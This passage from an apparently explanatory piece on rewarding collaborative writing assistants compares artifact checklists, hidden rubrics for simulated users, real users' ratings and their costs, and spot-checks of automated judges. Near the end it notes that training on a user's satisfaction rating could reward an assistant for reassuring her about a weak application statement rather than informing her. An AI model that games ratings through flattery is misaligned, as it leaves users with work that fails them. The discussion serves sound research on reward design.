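A grader can avoid comparing wording by using a checklist of what this particular user wants. Kim and colleagues already evaluate finished work this way. After each conversation, GPT-5.1 checks the final artifact against the most specific wishes in the simulated user's tree. In creative writing, training Qwen3-8B raised its discovery score from 35.2% to 45.2%, but the share of wishes that the finished text satisfied rose only from 30.4% to 33.7%. A model can evidently find out what someone wants without putting it in the document, so checking the artifact catches failures that a reward for discovery misses.

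Such a rubric is easy to produce for simulated users. A model can write it from the private notes that guide the simulated user, and the program can show it to the judge but not to the assistant. For the nurse's statement, the rubric might list the events that really happened and penalize any others. Grading would then reward asking again, because an assistant that hadn't asked couldn't reliably match the list.

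A list of goals extracted from a finished document describes what the document contains and may miss why the author wanted it. "Mentions the handover sheet" is easy to check. "Convinces an admissions tutor that the nurse notices risks" is closer to the purpose, but the judge has to predict how a stranger will react, and its bias toward polished writing again affects the grade. With real users, somebody also has to collect the goals before the conversation starts, when users may not know them yet. A rubric written at the start would miss any goals the nurse discovers later, and one written at the end may only describe the draft she was given.

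### The user's own rating

The nurse knows whether the story happened, so her own rating avoids the judge's most basic problem. It also reflects her personal taste, including on the kinds of questions that divide professional designers. But using real people is expensive. At $6.50 a conversation, the 30,000 or so conversations in one of Zeng and colleagues' training runs would cost about $195,000, compared with about $3,000 at the price of *SimulatorArena*'s simulated ones. Developers could use ratings from the public instead, but most people leave without giving feedback, and those who do respond may not be typical.

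Using people's ratings to check a judge at intervals would be cheaper than having people score every conversation. Automatic ratings have agreed with people's best when averaged over many conversations, so a drift between the two averages should be detectable. These checks wouldn't correct errors in the individual scores used for training.

The nurse's rating may also reflect the experience of making the document, as in CollabLLM's user study, and she gives it before the admissions tutor has read her statement. If she doesn't know what tutors look for, she may give a 9 to a statement that will fail, and training an assistant on that rating would reward it for reassuring her rather than explaining what they look for. The offer of a place would be a better measure of success, but it arrives months later and depends heavily on her grades and the other applicants.

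Narrower questions would help with part of this. The nurse can say in a few seconds whether everything in the statement is true, and her answer depends little on how much she enjoyed the chat. To learn whether the statement is persuasive, a developer would need to show it to someone who reads applications.
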